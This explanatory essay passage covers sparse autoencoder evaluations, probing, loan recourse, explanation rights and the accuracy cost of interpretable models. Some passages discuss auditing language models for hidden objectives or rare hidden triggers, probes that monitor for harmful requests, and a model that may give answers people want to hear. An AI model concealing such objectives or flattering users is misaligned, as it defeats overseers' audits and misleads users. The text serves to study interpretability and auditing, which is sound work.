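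loss recovered = (error with activations set to zero − error with the reconstruction) ÷ (error with activations set to zero − normal error)

If the model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 10 when the activations are set to zero, and is 2.4 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces them, the autoencoder recovers 7.6 of the 8 points lost, or 95%.

The third measure is an automated score for how well a feature can be described. A language model reads texts on which the feature is active and writes a description, such as "mentions of cooking". It then predicts, from the description alone, which of a set of new texts activate the feature. The score is the share it gets right. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly chosen text fragments than on a mixture that included the fragments with the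 strongest activations. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes tools for this kind of scoring, therefore samples texts from the whole range of activation strengths.

A feature's description can be accurate but dangerously incomplete. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a defect called *absorption*. A feature might be active on 95% of the words that start with S but inactive on a seemingly arbitrary remainder, because the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature when a more specific one covers those words. Someone who relied on the description "starts with S" would miss them. The paper also points out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, without teaching anyone anything about the network.

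### High scores without the right concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real language model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from concepts they knew. They gave 3,200 concepts random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four designs of autoencoder on these activations. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the concepts, and the best found 43%. Nearly all the concepts they found were common ones. Autoencoders could therefore miss a concept involved only in a hidden trigger, since it would presumably be rare.

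The researchers then restricted what some autoencoders could learn and trained them on activations from real language models. One version froze the features' directions at their random starting values, another froze the encoder's weights at theirs, and a third let the directions move only a little. The restricted autoencoders reached a description score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and were about as good at helping researchers edit single facts. They still learned something, since in the third version a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and the rest of the autoencoder trained as usual. But their score was so close to 0.90 that an ordinary autoencoder's score is weak evidence that it has found the right directions.

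*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied autoencoders to random transformers that had never learned anything from text. In many settings, the description and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about which words it received, so a feature can respond reliably to the word "bank" and be easy to describe well. The description may be correct, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned to do.

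More than one explanation may fit a network perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports tests in which researchers could list every candidate explanation of how a network worked. Several *circuits*, or subsets of the network's parts, reproduced its behaviour without error, and several algorithms matched its internal activity perfectly. For example, a network that flags applicants with exactly one of two features might check for "either, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the flags would be the same.

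If two accounts of a model agree on every possible input, an auditor may not care which is right. But researchers can compare accounts of a language model only on the inputs they try, and two accounts that agree on those could disagree on an untested one that sets off a hidden trigger.

### Do better scores make a more useful tool?

An autoencoder could be useful even if its features are not the network's own concepts. To see whether the standard measures predict usefulness, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Some were practical tasks, such as making a model forget hazardous biology while keeping its other knowledge. The rankings changed from one measure to another. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, had slightly worse reconstruction than the leading designs at the same sparsity,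 but it was much better at separating concepts. Larger autoencoders generally had better reconstruction and description scores, but in most designs they were worse at isolating a concept in a few features.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares autoencoders' interpretability scores with how well they work for *steering*, which means changing a model's output by strengthening a feature. The rank correlation was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation weakened, and sometimes became negative, as the number of active features grew.

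The necessity test requires a comparison with methods that don't use an autoencoder, which these comparisons leave out. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) included several such methods. It used lists of 500 concepts and tested two layers in each of two Gemma models. In the detection task, a method had to recognise whether a passage contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering task, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score combined these ratings and was zero if any of them was zero.

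One of the simplest alternatives is *difference in means*. Researchers average the activations for passages with the concept, subtract the average for passages without it, and use the result as the concept's direction.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with labelled examples to choose the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
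| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Asking or instructing a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Further training (a cheap method called LoRA) | not applicable | 0.615 |

The ordinary autoencoder did worse at detection than a program that counted words. Bad labels were probably much of the problem, since using labelled examples to pick a better feature raised the autoencoder's AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. But picking features this way didn't help with steering, where plain instructions beat the autoencoder in 94.5% of comparisons.

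Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this result. With their own method of selecting and labelling features, which also uses supervision, sparse autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA. This is a large improvement, although LoRA was well behind plain instructions in Wu and colleagues' results. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that sparsity, measured by how few features are active, may not be crucial for steering.

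Safety researchers might still prefer a method of steering that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to do this by strengthening the features behind a model's refusals. The model became better at refusing unsafe requests, even when users tried hard to get around its refusals, but it performed worse on a range of ordinary tasks, including ones with safe inputs.

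### Recognising known concepts

Developers also want to know what a model is representing while it runs, for example to raise an alarm. The standard tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled texts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected autoencoders to help when probing is hard, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features might need less data and be harder to fool than one that uses every activation.

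They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then added probes based on autoencoders to the practitioner's options. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose the new probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new examples fell slightly. The new probes also did not improve overall performance when examples were few or mostly of one kind. In direct comparisons with an ordinary probe, they did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 in French translations of the same texts.

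An earlier project at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a weak baseline can produce such an advantage. Their autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token of each text, and on 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use every token but the baseline still had only the last. The figure fell to 8.7% after the researchers built a better baseline that also used every token. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

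The autoencoders did have one interesting success. A feature for ungrammatical text revealed mislabelled sentences in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An ordinary probe could also find these sentences, but the single feature was considerably more accurate about whether they were grammatical.

In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied a task closer to safety, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises and harmless requests that looked dangerous. Ordinary probes were almost perfect on both sets. Probes based on a few autoencoder features, which the researchers had expected to carry over better to the new prompts, did well on familiar prompts but worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders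 further on chatbot conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The autoencoders were useful for checking the data. They quickly revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, so the autoencoders may have improved the results of the methods they were compared with. However, the team thinks it could probably have found the differences without the autoencoders, given more time.

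After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Their experiment also suggests that a developer can monitor a model for a known danger without understanding much about the model. A probe's weights indicate where in the activations the information is, but nobody needs to examine them for the probe to work as an alarm.

### Looking for a hidden objective

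A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and might reveal something nobody thought to check. In the comments on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, one of the researchers accepts that the negative results are not very important to someone who wants autoencoders only for discovery.

Anthropic ran an exercise in 2025 in which teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective. As with the planted faults in image classifiers, researchers knew the right answer and could judge the audits against it. According to Sam Marks, one of the researchers involved, autoencoders initially seemed to be the best technique, but semantic search proved a good alternative. Semantic search finds passages by their meaning instead of their exact words, and an auditor can use it on the model's training data without looking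 inside the model. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had realised.

This weakens the case for interpretability mainly when auditors have the training data. Developers normally have it, but an outside auditor might get only the finished model. Searching the data also works best when it contains some trace of the objective, and a search might find nothing if the model learned a bad objective that no document described.

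Anthropic also examined internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude, its own language model. Orgad and colleagues cite this as an example of interpretability work that is both concrete and well validated. The audit is better evidence of practical use than a high description score. But to show that reading activations was necessary, Anthropic would have to compare what it found with what auditors could find by other means in the same time.

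### Training a network to be readable

Developers could instead train a language model whose own parts are easier to describe, which is closer to choosing Model B over Model C. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer that keeps only its strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Using a language model to describe 100 randomly chosen neurons (single units of the network) gave the following average scores:

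| Network | Description score |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, equally wide | 0.667 |
| Ordinary, equally good at predicting text | 0.605 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |

The sparse network was more readable, but it had to be eight times as wide as an ordinary network to perform equally well. OpenAI's 2025 work on sparse networks restricts the weights instead, setting most of them to zero so that each part of the network depends on only a few others. This restriction also reduces capability.

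The comparison is fair because both networks predict text equally well and the same procedure scored both. It is strong evidence that neurons in the sparse network are easier to describe, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find a hidden objective in that network any faster. Knowing when each neuron is active may not be enough for that, because she would also need to know how the neurons work together.

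### Proxy tasks or full understanding

Researchers disagree about what to aim for after such results. One aim is to recover the true concepts and computations inside a network. Smith and colleagues doubt that autoencoders are close to this, and are unsure whether "true concepts" exist. They think imperfect understanding could still be valuable if it helped people debug a mysterious failure or recognise deception. They argue that if a method will eventually be good enough for such tasks, it should already let researchers do something they couldn't easily do otherwise.

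Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team and his colleagues turned this into a general programme later in 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Recognising harmful requests could serve as a proxy task, since researchers can score it now and it resembles the problems they care about. Proxy tasks give quick feedback, without which the team might have spent more years improving reconstruction scores.

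The best argument for full understanding is that success on proxy tasks can't establish that a model is free of dangerous mechanisms. A method that finds 95 of 100 planted faults may miss the only real one. Marks says many people were excited about autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", which depends on exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability. If auditors had a complete list of a model's mechanisms, they could check that none was dangerous. But Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary autoencoders left about 15% of the variation in activations unexplained, and a rare trigger could easily be in that part. (Bau's defence of curiosity also favours full understanding, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a model is safe to release.)

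Marks himself doubts that exhaustive understanding would be much more valuable than a rough version. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He disagrees with the DeepMind team about the choice of proxy tasks. He argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because an ordinary probe with good labelled data can already find the relevant information. On this view, the probing experiments found that the classifier they tested doesn't generalise better when it uses only a few concepts, but they didn't test whether autoencoders find a model's concepts.

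A member of the DeepMind team replied that probing was only one of his reasons. He wrote that other applications had also failed, that autoencoders had many known defects, and that most of the successes seemed contrived. He added that good uses should be easier to find if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped.

Marks prefers to test interpretability on tasks where no available data separate good behaviour from bad. Suppose a model always gives the answer that people rate as correct. It might be outputting what it represents as true, or what it predicts the person believes, and the two will match whenever the person is right. A probe trained on those cases can't distinguish them, but someone who could interpret the model's features might see which one it was using.

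Marks and his colleagues had tried something similar with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features they recognised as being about gender, without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will succeed on harder problems, but he still thinks it could solve problems where almost nothing else has a chance.

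Another commenter doubted that such problems would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability. For the model that may be giving the answers people want to hear, they could write questions that most people confidently get wrong but that the model has the information to answer correctly. Two teams could test which approach works better by auditing a model with a planted fault, with one team reading features and the other spending the same number of hours writing such questions.

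## Recourse and reasons for people affected by a decision

An auditor may want to know everything a model could do, but a refused applicant has a narrower question: what would she have to change to get the loan? Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat this as a search problem. Let x be her record, a a change to it, f the model, and A(x) the set of changes she could really make. The task is to

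minimise cost(a; x)

subject to f(x + a) = approve, with a in A(x)

The set A(x) leaves out impossible changes, such as becoming younger or having half a credit card. If no change in the set leads to approval, the applicant has no recourse, and the lender will keep refusing her as long as it uses the model and the set stays the same.

### The applicant's options

Model B gives the applicant 43 points, seven short of approval. Each percentage point of card use lowers her score by a quarter of a point, so she has to cut her card use by 28 percentage points, from 80% to 52%. For Model C, suppose the lender's computer searches altered copies of her record and finds that 60% is low enough. The last column of the table assumes her card limit is $10,000.

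| Model | Change that gets her approved | What she has to pay off |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wait four years | Paying doesn't help |
| B | Cut card use from 80% to 52% | $2,800 |
| C | Cut card use from 80% to 60% | $2,000 |

The simplest model, Model A, gives her the least recourse. The figure for Model C is invented, and another applicant might do better with Model B, but no applicant can make Model A's only feature change faster.

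Paying off debt is not her only option under Model B. She could cut her card use to 64% and raise her income from $40,000 to $50,000, which would add 4 + 3 = 7 points. To find the cheapest option, somebody has to decide how to compare a dollar of debt with a dollar of income. Ustun and colleagues suggest using each feature's percentile rank in the population:

cost = the largest shift in rank among the features that change

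Suppose cutting her card use to 52% moves her 20 percentiles. The combined plan moves her 11 percentiles on card use and 12 on income, so it is easier by this measure (0.12 instead of 0.20). But she may find it much harder to raise her income by a quarter than to pay off another $1,200.

In one of Ustun and colleagues' experiments, making a model simpler reduced recourse. They trained logistic regressions on the records of 30,000 people to predict who would default on a credit card payment. Training with a larger penalty pushed more of the 16 weights to zero, with only a minor effect on test error. At low penalties, everyone the model turned down had recourse. At higher penalties, some people lost it because the model used fewer features that they could change. For those who still had recourse, the paper's measure of how difficult the changes would be rose from a median of 0.20 to 0.39.

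These people had no recourse because one feature recorded whether they had *ever* defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues point out that a developer could instead record whether someone had defaulted *recently*, which would restore recourse without changing the number of features. They don't claim that simpler models generally offer less recourse, and a penalty could just as well remove the features that people can't change.

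Another of their experiments compared two logistic regressions with the same ten features. The researchers trained one on people of all ages and the other only on people aged 35 or over, then set both to approve 10% of people. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. Nobody could have predicted this difference from a formal measure of interpretability, because the models were of the same type and used the same features.

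Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that simple models have one advantage for recourse, which is that people can check their options without much training or a computer. The applicant can work out the 52% herself with Model B, along with any combination of changes that suits her better. With Model C, she has to trust the lender's search, and the lender might make a mistake or not look very hard.

But the lender could give her this assurance in other ways. It could promise in writing to approve her if she reaches 60% within a year and nothing else on her record changes. That would be more useful to her than Model B's formula, which the lender could replace while she was still paying off her card. An online calculator would let her try out her own combinations, and credit bureaus already offer such simulators for their scores. Reading the model is most useful to her if the lender won't provide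 these things, or if she has reason to doubt them.

### Refusals that nothing can change

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, study *fixed predictions*, which stay the same whatever a person does. They give an example with only two features, whether someone has applied before and whether she is at least 60:

| Applied before | 60 or older | Repaid | Did not repay | Most accurate prediction |
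|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

Nobody can get younger or undo an earlier application, so the 42 people in the last row, including the 15 who would repay, can never be approved. The model makes fewer errors than any other model with these two features. Anyone could memorise it in a few seconds, and the 42 would then know exactly why they can never be approved.

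Kothari and colleagues find fixed predictions in real models by listing every record a person could reach, which they call her *reachable set*, and running the model on each one. If the model rejects all of them, the prediction is fixed. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any type of model, and the same list can be reused for several models. But it requires features with a limited number of possible values, so the researchers first divided quantities like income into bands.

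They applied it to three credit datasets, with three types of model for each. XGBoost, like Model C, adds up the outputs of many trees. The percentages are shares of the people each model turned down.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| german | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| givemecredit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

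Logistic regression is usually considered interpretable and XGBoost a black box, yet they gave fixed refusals to almost the same share of people on each of the three datasets. The random forest gave the most fixed refusals on two datasets and by far the fewest on the third. Model type is therefore a poor guide to recourse. On the heloc data, a lender could have avoided many fixed refusals by choosing XGBoost over the random forest, with almost no loss in how well the model ranked applicants.

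These figures probably understate the problem. Kothari and colleagues counted only the limits that apply to everyone, such as being unable to get younger. An applicant who can't work more hours because she looks after a relative faces further limits. The researchers therefore recommend using such an audit to show that a model does harm, not to certify that it is safe.

A simple model doesn't guarantee realistic advice either. Kothari and colleagues tested the method Ustun and colleagues designed for linear models. On the heloc data, it recommended impossible changes to 41.1% of the people whom the logistic regression refused. The method could enforce limits on individual features, but not limits that link several features. For example, a person can't add two years of credit history without also getting two years older. With only some of the simpler limits in force, about 99% of refused people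 appeared to have recourse, although the true figure was 77.8%. Another method made the opposite mistake for 21.1% of the people refused by the XGBoost model, finding no recourse when they did have it.

Kothari and colleagues also prove a guarantee that depends on a model's errors, not on whether it is a short rule or a neural network. Suppose 800 past borrowers repaid, and the applicant could reach the records of 80 of them. Any model that would refuse fewer than 80 of the 800 must approve at least one record she could reach, so she has recourse. A lender that switched to a simpler, less accurate model could lose the guarantee if that model refused more borrowers who would repay.

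Fixed refusals are also hard to correct from experience, since a lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

### What a recommended change takes for granted

Telling someone which features to change may not help her, even if the model would approve the altered record. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies the assumptions in the first column below. The other two columns apply them to the lender's models.

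| Assumption | How it could fail for the applicant | Does reading the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| The change corresponds to a real action | "Raise your income" may mean finding a new job in a more expensive city | No |
| The training data are enough to compare changes in different features | Twelve percentiles of income may take her years, and twelve of card use a month | No |
| The features matter only for this decision | Paying off the card leaves her with nothing for the rent | No |
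| The model stays the same | The lender retrains it while she is saving | No |
| Going further in the same direction never hurts | Model C approves her at 60% but refuses her at 55% | Yes, since Model B always gives more points for lower card use |
| The outcome is only yes or no | She gets the loan at an interest rate she can't afford | Only if the same formula sets the rate |

A readable formula clearly helps with only one of these. For most of the others, the lender would have to ask about her circumstances or commit to a future decision.

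Barocas and colleagues also warn that explanations of this kind give decision-makers unchecked power, because they highlight some features and withhold others. A lender that wanted to sell debt advice could mention her card and leave out her income. One remedy is to offer several options. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early proposal to explain decisions by the changes that would have altered them, notes that a varied set of changes is often more informative than the closest one alone.

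The more detail the lender gives, though, the more it reveals about its model, and Barocas and colleagues see a tension between useful explanations and secrecy. The tension is worse for simple models. Four exact cut-offs, if they were different enough, would let someone reconstruct all of Model B's decisions, whereas reconstructing Model C's would take far more. A lender that wants to keep its model secret therefore has a reason to disclose less about a simple one. Ustun and colleagues mention a German project to reconstruct a real credit score, the Schufa score, by crowdsourcing.

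### Getting the loan and being able to repay it

The applicant could also reach 52% without paying off any debt, by getting a higher card limit. If the card company raised her limit from $10,000 to $15,400, her $8,000 of debt would be just under 52% of the new limit, and Model B would approve her. If she then defaulted, she would be worse off than if the lender had refused her again.

The recourse problem can't rule out such changes because it is defined only by what the model would do, so some of the resulting advice is absurd. Ustun and colleagues generated a list of changes for a 28-year-old whom a logistic regression had turned down, and one item included having a payment 60 to 89 days late, though she had none. The model had probably given one count of late payments a misleading weight because the different counts tend to rise together, like the two income records in the earlier lending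 example.

Reading the weights could expose that mistake, since most people know that late payments are a bad sign. It wouldn't show whether paying off a card causes people to become more reliable borrowers. Ustun and colleagues suggest using estimates of such causal effects to keep only the changes that are likely to improve the real outcome as well as the prediction. The lender could also check whether people who acted on its advice repaid as often as others with the same score.

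How much recourse people should have depends on the application. Kothari and colleagues want lending models to respond to what people do, but they prefer fixed predictions in content moderation, where people trying to change the result may want to post harmful material.

### Mistakes in the record

Recourse is the wrong remedy if the lender has made an error. Suppose the applicant was using 40% of her limit and the lender's record wrongly showed 80%. Her correct score would be 53, so she should already have the loan. Advice to cut her card use to 52% would be useless, because she is already below that.

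To contest the decision, she mainly needs to see the data the lender used, and someone has to correct the record and run the model again. This is as easy with Model C as with Model B. But a readable model lets her see which errors are worth pursuing. For example, correcting a wrongly recorded late payment would still leave her short of approval under Model B, though she may want the record put right anyway.

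The Austrian customer whose phone contract led to the European ruling was in a similar position. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, yet she failed the automated credit check. She needed to know what the credit agency had done with her data, since tips on improving her finances were of little use to her.

Someone can also contest the rule itself. If a model penalised applicants for having two phone numbers on file, an applicant might accept that she had two and still argue that this shouldn't count against her. To argue this, she needs to know that the model uses phone numbers and how much they affected her result. The lender could find out by rerunning the model with one number removed, whatever kind of model it is. A list of recommended changes would probably not be enough, because it might mention only her card.

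She may also want reasons even if she can't change anything and has no error to report. Ustun and colleagues point out that the changes that would reverse a decision are not necessarily the main reasons for it. Her short credit history may have counted heavily against her, but advice about what to do this year would leave it out.

### A right to an explanation

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to such reasons. The argument rests on *informed self-advocacy*, which is the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. It assumes that people have a right if it is necessary to protect an important and widespread interest against a standing threat, and if the cost is tolerable. It then runs roughly as follows:

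1. People have an important interest in informed self-advocacy, particularly in institutions that have power over them and that they did not choose to join.
2. Opaque decisions seriously threaten this interest.
3. Protecting it requires explanations based on rules, both causal and normative.
4. The cost of providing them is tolerable.

A causal explanation would identify the rule and the facts that led the lender to refuse the applicant. A normative explanation would give the lender's justification for that rule. Lending is an imperfect example of premise 1 because she can apply elsewhere, though this won't help her much if every lender buys the same credit score.

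Model B's formula is already a rule, so premise 3 might seem to favour simple models. Model C is equivalent to 8,000 rules, which would be useless to her as an explanation, so the lender would have to summarise them, for example by telling her that reducing her card use to 60% would have changed the result. That would help her get this loan, but to plan her finances over several years, she would need to know how the model treats many possible records. A calculator could show her that without the lender having to use a simpler model.

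A simple model doesn't supply the normative explanation. Model A's rule is clear, but it doesn't explain why the lender should refuse someone with six years of credit history, a high income and no debts. To justify the rule, the lender would need evidence about who repays and an argument that it is fair to judge people by the length of their credit history.

*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. It distinguishes several versions of this right, including a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason, roughly the idea that institutions must justify their power in terms that everyone subject to it could accept.

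Another objection is to premise 4. An explanation helps the applicant stand up for herself only if it is true and she can check it. In some decisions, nobody can fix the criteria in advance. A committee choosing which research to fund may discover what matters only as it reads the proposals, and forcing it to follow rules that outsiders can check might lead to worse choices. The problem affects human decisions as well as algorithmic ones. The objection is weaker for credit, because the lender already has a criterion, repayment. Moving from Model C to Model B would also lower accuracy by only two percentage points.

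If these objections succeed, they also undermine any duty to use a simple model for the sake of explanation. If Vredenburgh is right, we still need a further argument to show that only a simple model can provide what people need. The case for recourse doesn't depend on this debate, because a lender can owe people a realistic way to change a decision even if it doesn't owe them an explanation.

### What the law requires

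European and American law both give refused applicants some right to information, but none of the rules below limits a model's size, requires it to be divisible into parts a person can read, or prescribes a model type.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that it has been legally controversial whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Austrian case, C-203/22, clarified the duty to provide this information. An Austrian court had already found, in a final decision, that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, broke the rules by giving the customer too little information. The court where she tried to enforce that decision then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had to do in practice.

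In February 2025 the Court ruled that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A post-hoc explanation, such as a small tree that only approximates Model C, might be concise and intelligible but could describe a procedure that the lender never actually applied to the customer. Rerunning Model C on altered records avoids this problem, and fits the Court's suggestion of telling people how far different data would have changed the result. The Court did not consider handing over the algorithm sufficient, so even a lender with Model B would have to explain it. A company that claims trade secrets doesn't automatically escape this duty, since Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes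 closed proceedings for such cases.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* says the organisation using the system must provide these explanations when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The right applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* includes evaluating people's creditworthiness among these uses, so the article is relevant to the lender.

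It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of the Act until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 is not in those sections, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the postponed sections take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If an applicant invoked Article 86 today, the lender would probably dispute that it applies, so for now the GDPR gives her the firmer claim.

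In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. According to Ustun and colleagues, one of the Act's aims is to teach consumers how to obtain credit, but the notices may not contain anything people can act on. Under the federal commentary described in the first section, the lender could list "proportion of card limit used" without saying that the proportion was 52%, or even that it was too high.

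Even when a formula is readable, the principal reasons for a decision depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Compared with someone who has 10 years of credit history and uses 10% of her card limit, the applicant loses 14 points under Model B for having only 3 years of history and 17.5 for her card use, so card use comes first. Compared with someone who has 15 years of history and the same low card use, she loses 24 points for her history, so history comes first. Both rankings follow from the formula, but only the first has something she can change this year at the top.

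## Trading accuracy for interpretability

Per hundred applicants, Model B gets two more predictions wrong than Model C, and Model A gets five more wrong than Model C. These figures compare only three particular models, so they don't show how much accuracy a lender must give up for interpretability. The lender might be able to find a readable model that is as accurate as Model C.

### When a restriction costs accuracy

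Suppose a developer considers a large collection of models, H, and then decides to allow only the interpretable ones, H_I. Every model in H_I is also in H, so

lowest error in H_I ≥ lowest error in H

The restriction can't lower the minimum error, because the developer could have picked the best interpretable model anyway. It might not raise it either. Fazelpour states the condition using the set of accurate models, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest:

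set of accurate models = all models in H with error ≤ lowest error + ε

If this set contains at least one interpretable model, the restriction costs at most ε. It costs more only if the set contains none.

Suppose Model C is the best model in H, with an error of 17%, and Model B has an error of 19%. Model B belongs to the set if the margin is two percentage points but not if it is one. So two people who agree about every model's accuracy can still disagree about whether there is a trade-off if they tolerate different margins.

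Adding a post-hoc explanation to Model C doesn't restrict the choice of model, but some other requests for interpretability restrict it indirectly. For example, doctors may need a margin of error with each prediction, and Fazelpour points out that the methods for calculating one have a firmer theoretical basis for linear and logistic models than for deep neural networks.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that accuracy never trades off against *explanation*, because a longer explanation is still an explanation. On their view, a list of the 2,500 operations behind one of Model C's refusals would explain the refusal, even though nobody could understand the list. Complexity does reduce understanding, which is what the lender would be giving up accuracy to get.

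### The price of interpretability

To measure the price, a developer has to compare the best models at each level of complexity. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, set this up as a series of searches, each for the most accurate model that stays within a given limit:

price of limit k = lowest error with complexity ≤ k − lowest error with no limit

In a small example, they predict a child's age from height and weight, after rescaling both. The best model is

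age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

where age is measured from the average. The table gives the average squared error at each limit. The middle row follows from their other figures.

| Features allowed | Best model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always predict the average age | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1.27 × height | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight | 0.25 |

Limiting the model to one feature reduces accuracy by 0.17. Similarly, the lender's two-point gap measures the accuracy lost by using a points score only if Model B is the most accurate points score available and Model C is the most accurate model of any kind. If the developer trained Model B carelessly, the gap overstates the loss.

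Bertsimas and colleagues also noticed that counting features leaves something out. They treat reading a model as learning one term at a time. Someone who starts with the height term has a partial model with an error of 1.13. Someone who starts with the body weight term, −0.94 × weight, has an error of 4.74, worse than knowing nothing, because this term alone predicts that heavier children are younger. Both people reach the same two-feature model in two steps. The researchers therefore propose measures that also depend on how accurate the partial models are.

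The accuracy lost on the same data can vary with the formal measure of interpretability the developer picks. In each case, the result is how much accuracy the model loses to satisfy that measure. If the measure fails the validity test, the lender gives up accuracy without anyone understanding the model better.

### Limited data can reverse the result

The inequality above compares the best models that exist, but a developer has to find a good one from a limited number of past cases. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, split a trained model's error on new cases into two parts:

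error = lowest error in the collection + extra error from picking the wrong model

Restricting the collection of models may raise the lowest error and cannot reduce it. But it can reduce the extra error, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a model that fits the past cases by luck. In the invented figures below, the extra error shrinks with the square root of the number of past loans.

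| Past loans | Models allowed | Lowest error | Extra error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | All | 15% | 7% | 22% |
| 500 | Interpretable only | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| 50,000 | All | 15% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| 50,000 | Interpretable only | 18% | 0.2% | 18.2% |

With 500 loans, the restriction improves accuracy by two points. With 50,000, it costs 2.5.

The square root comes from a standard result in learning theory. If the developer picks the model that makes the fewest errors on m past cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the extra error is at most a constant times

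√((d + log(1/δ)) ÷ m)

Here d is the *VC dimension* of the collection, which is the largest number of cases that its models can fit perfectly whatever the outcomes were. Rules like Model A's approve anyone with at least some number of years of credit history. These rules can fit any one borrower, but they can't fit two if the one with the longer history defaulted and the other repaid, so d is 1. Adding models to a collection never lowers d.

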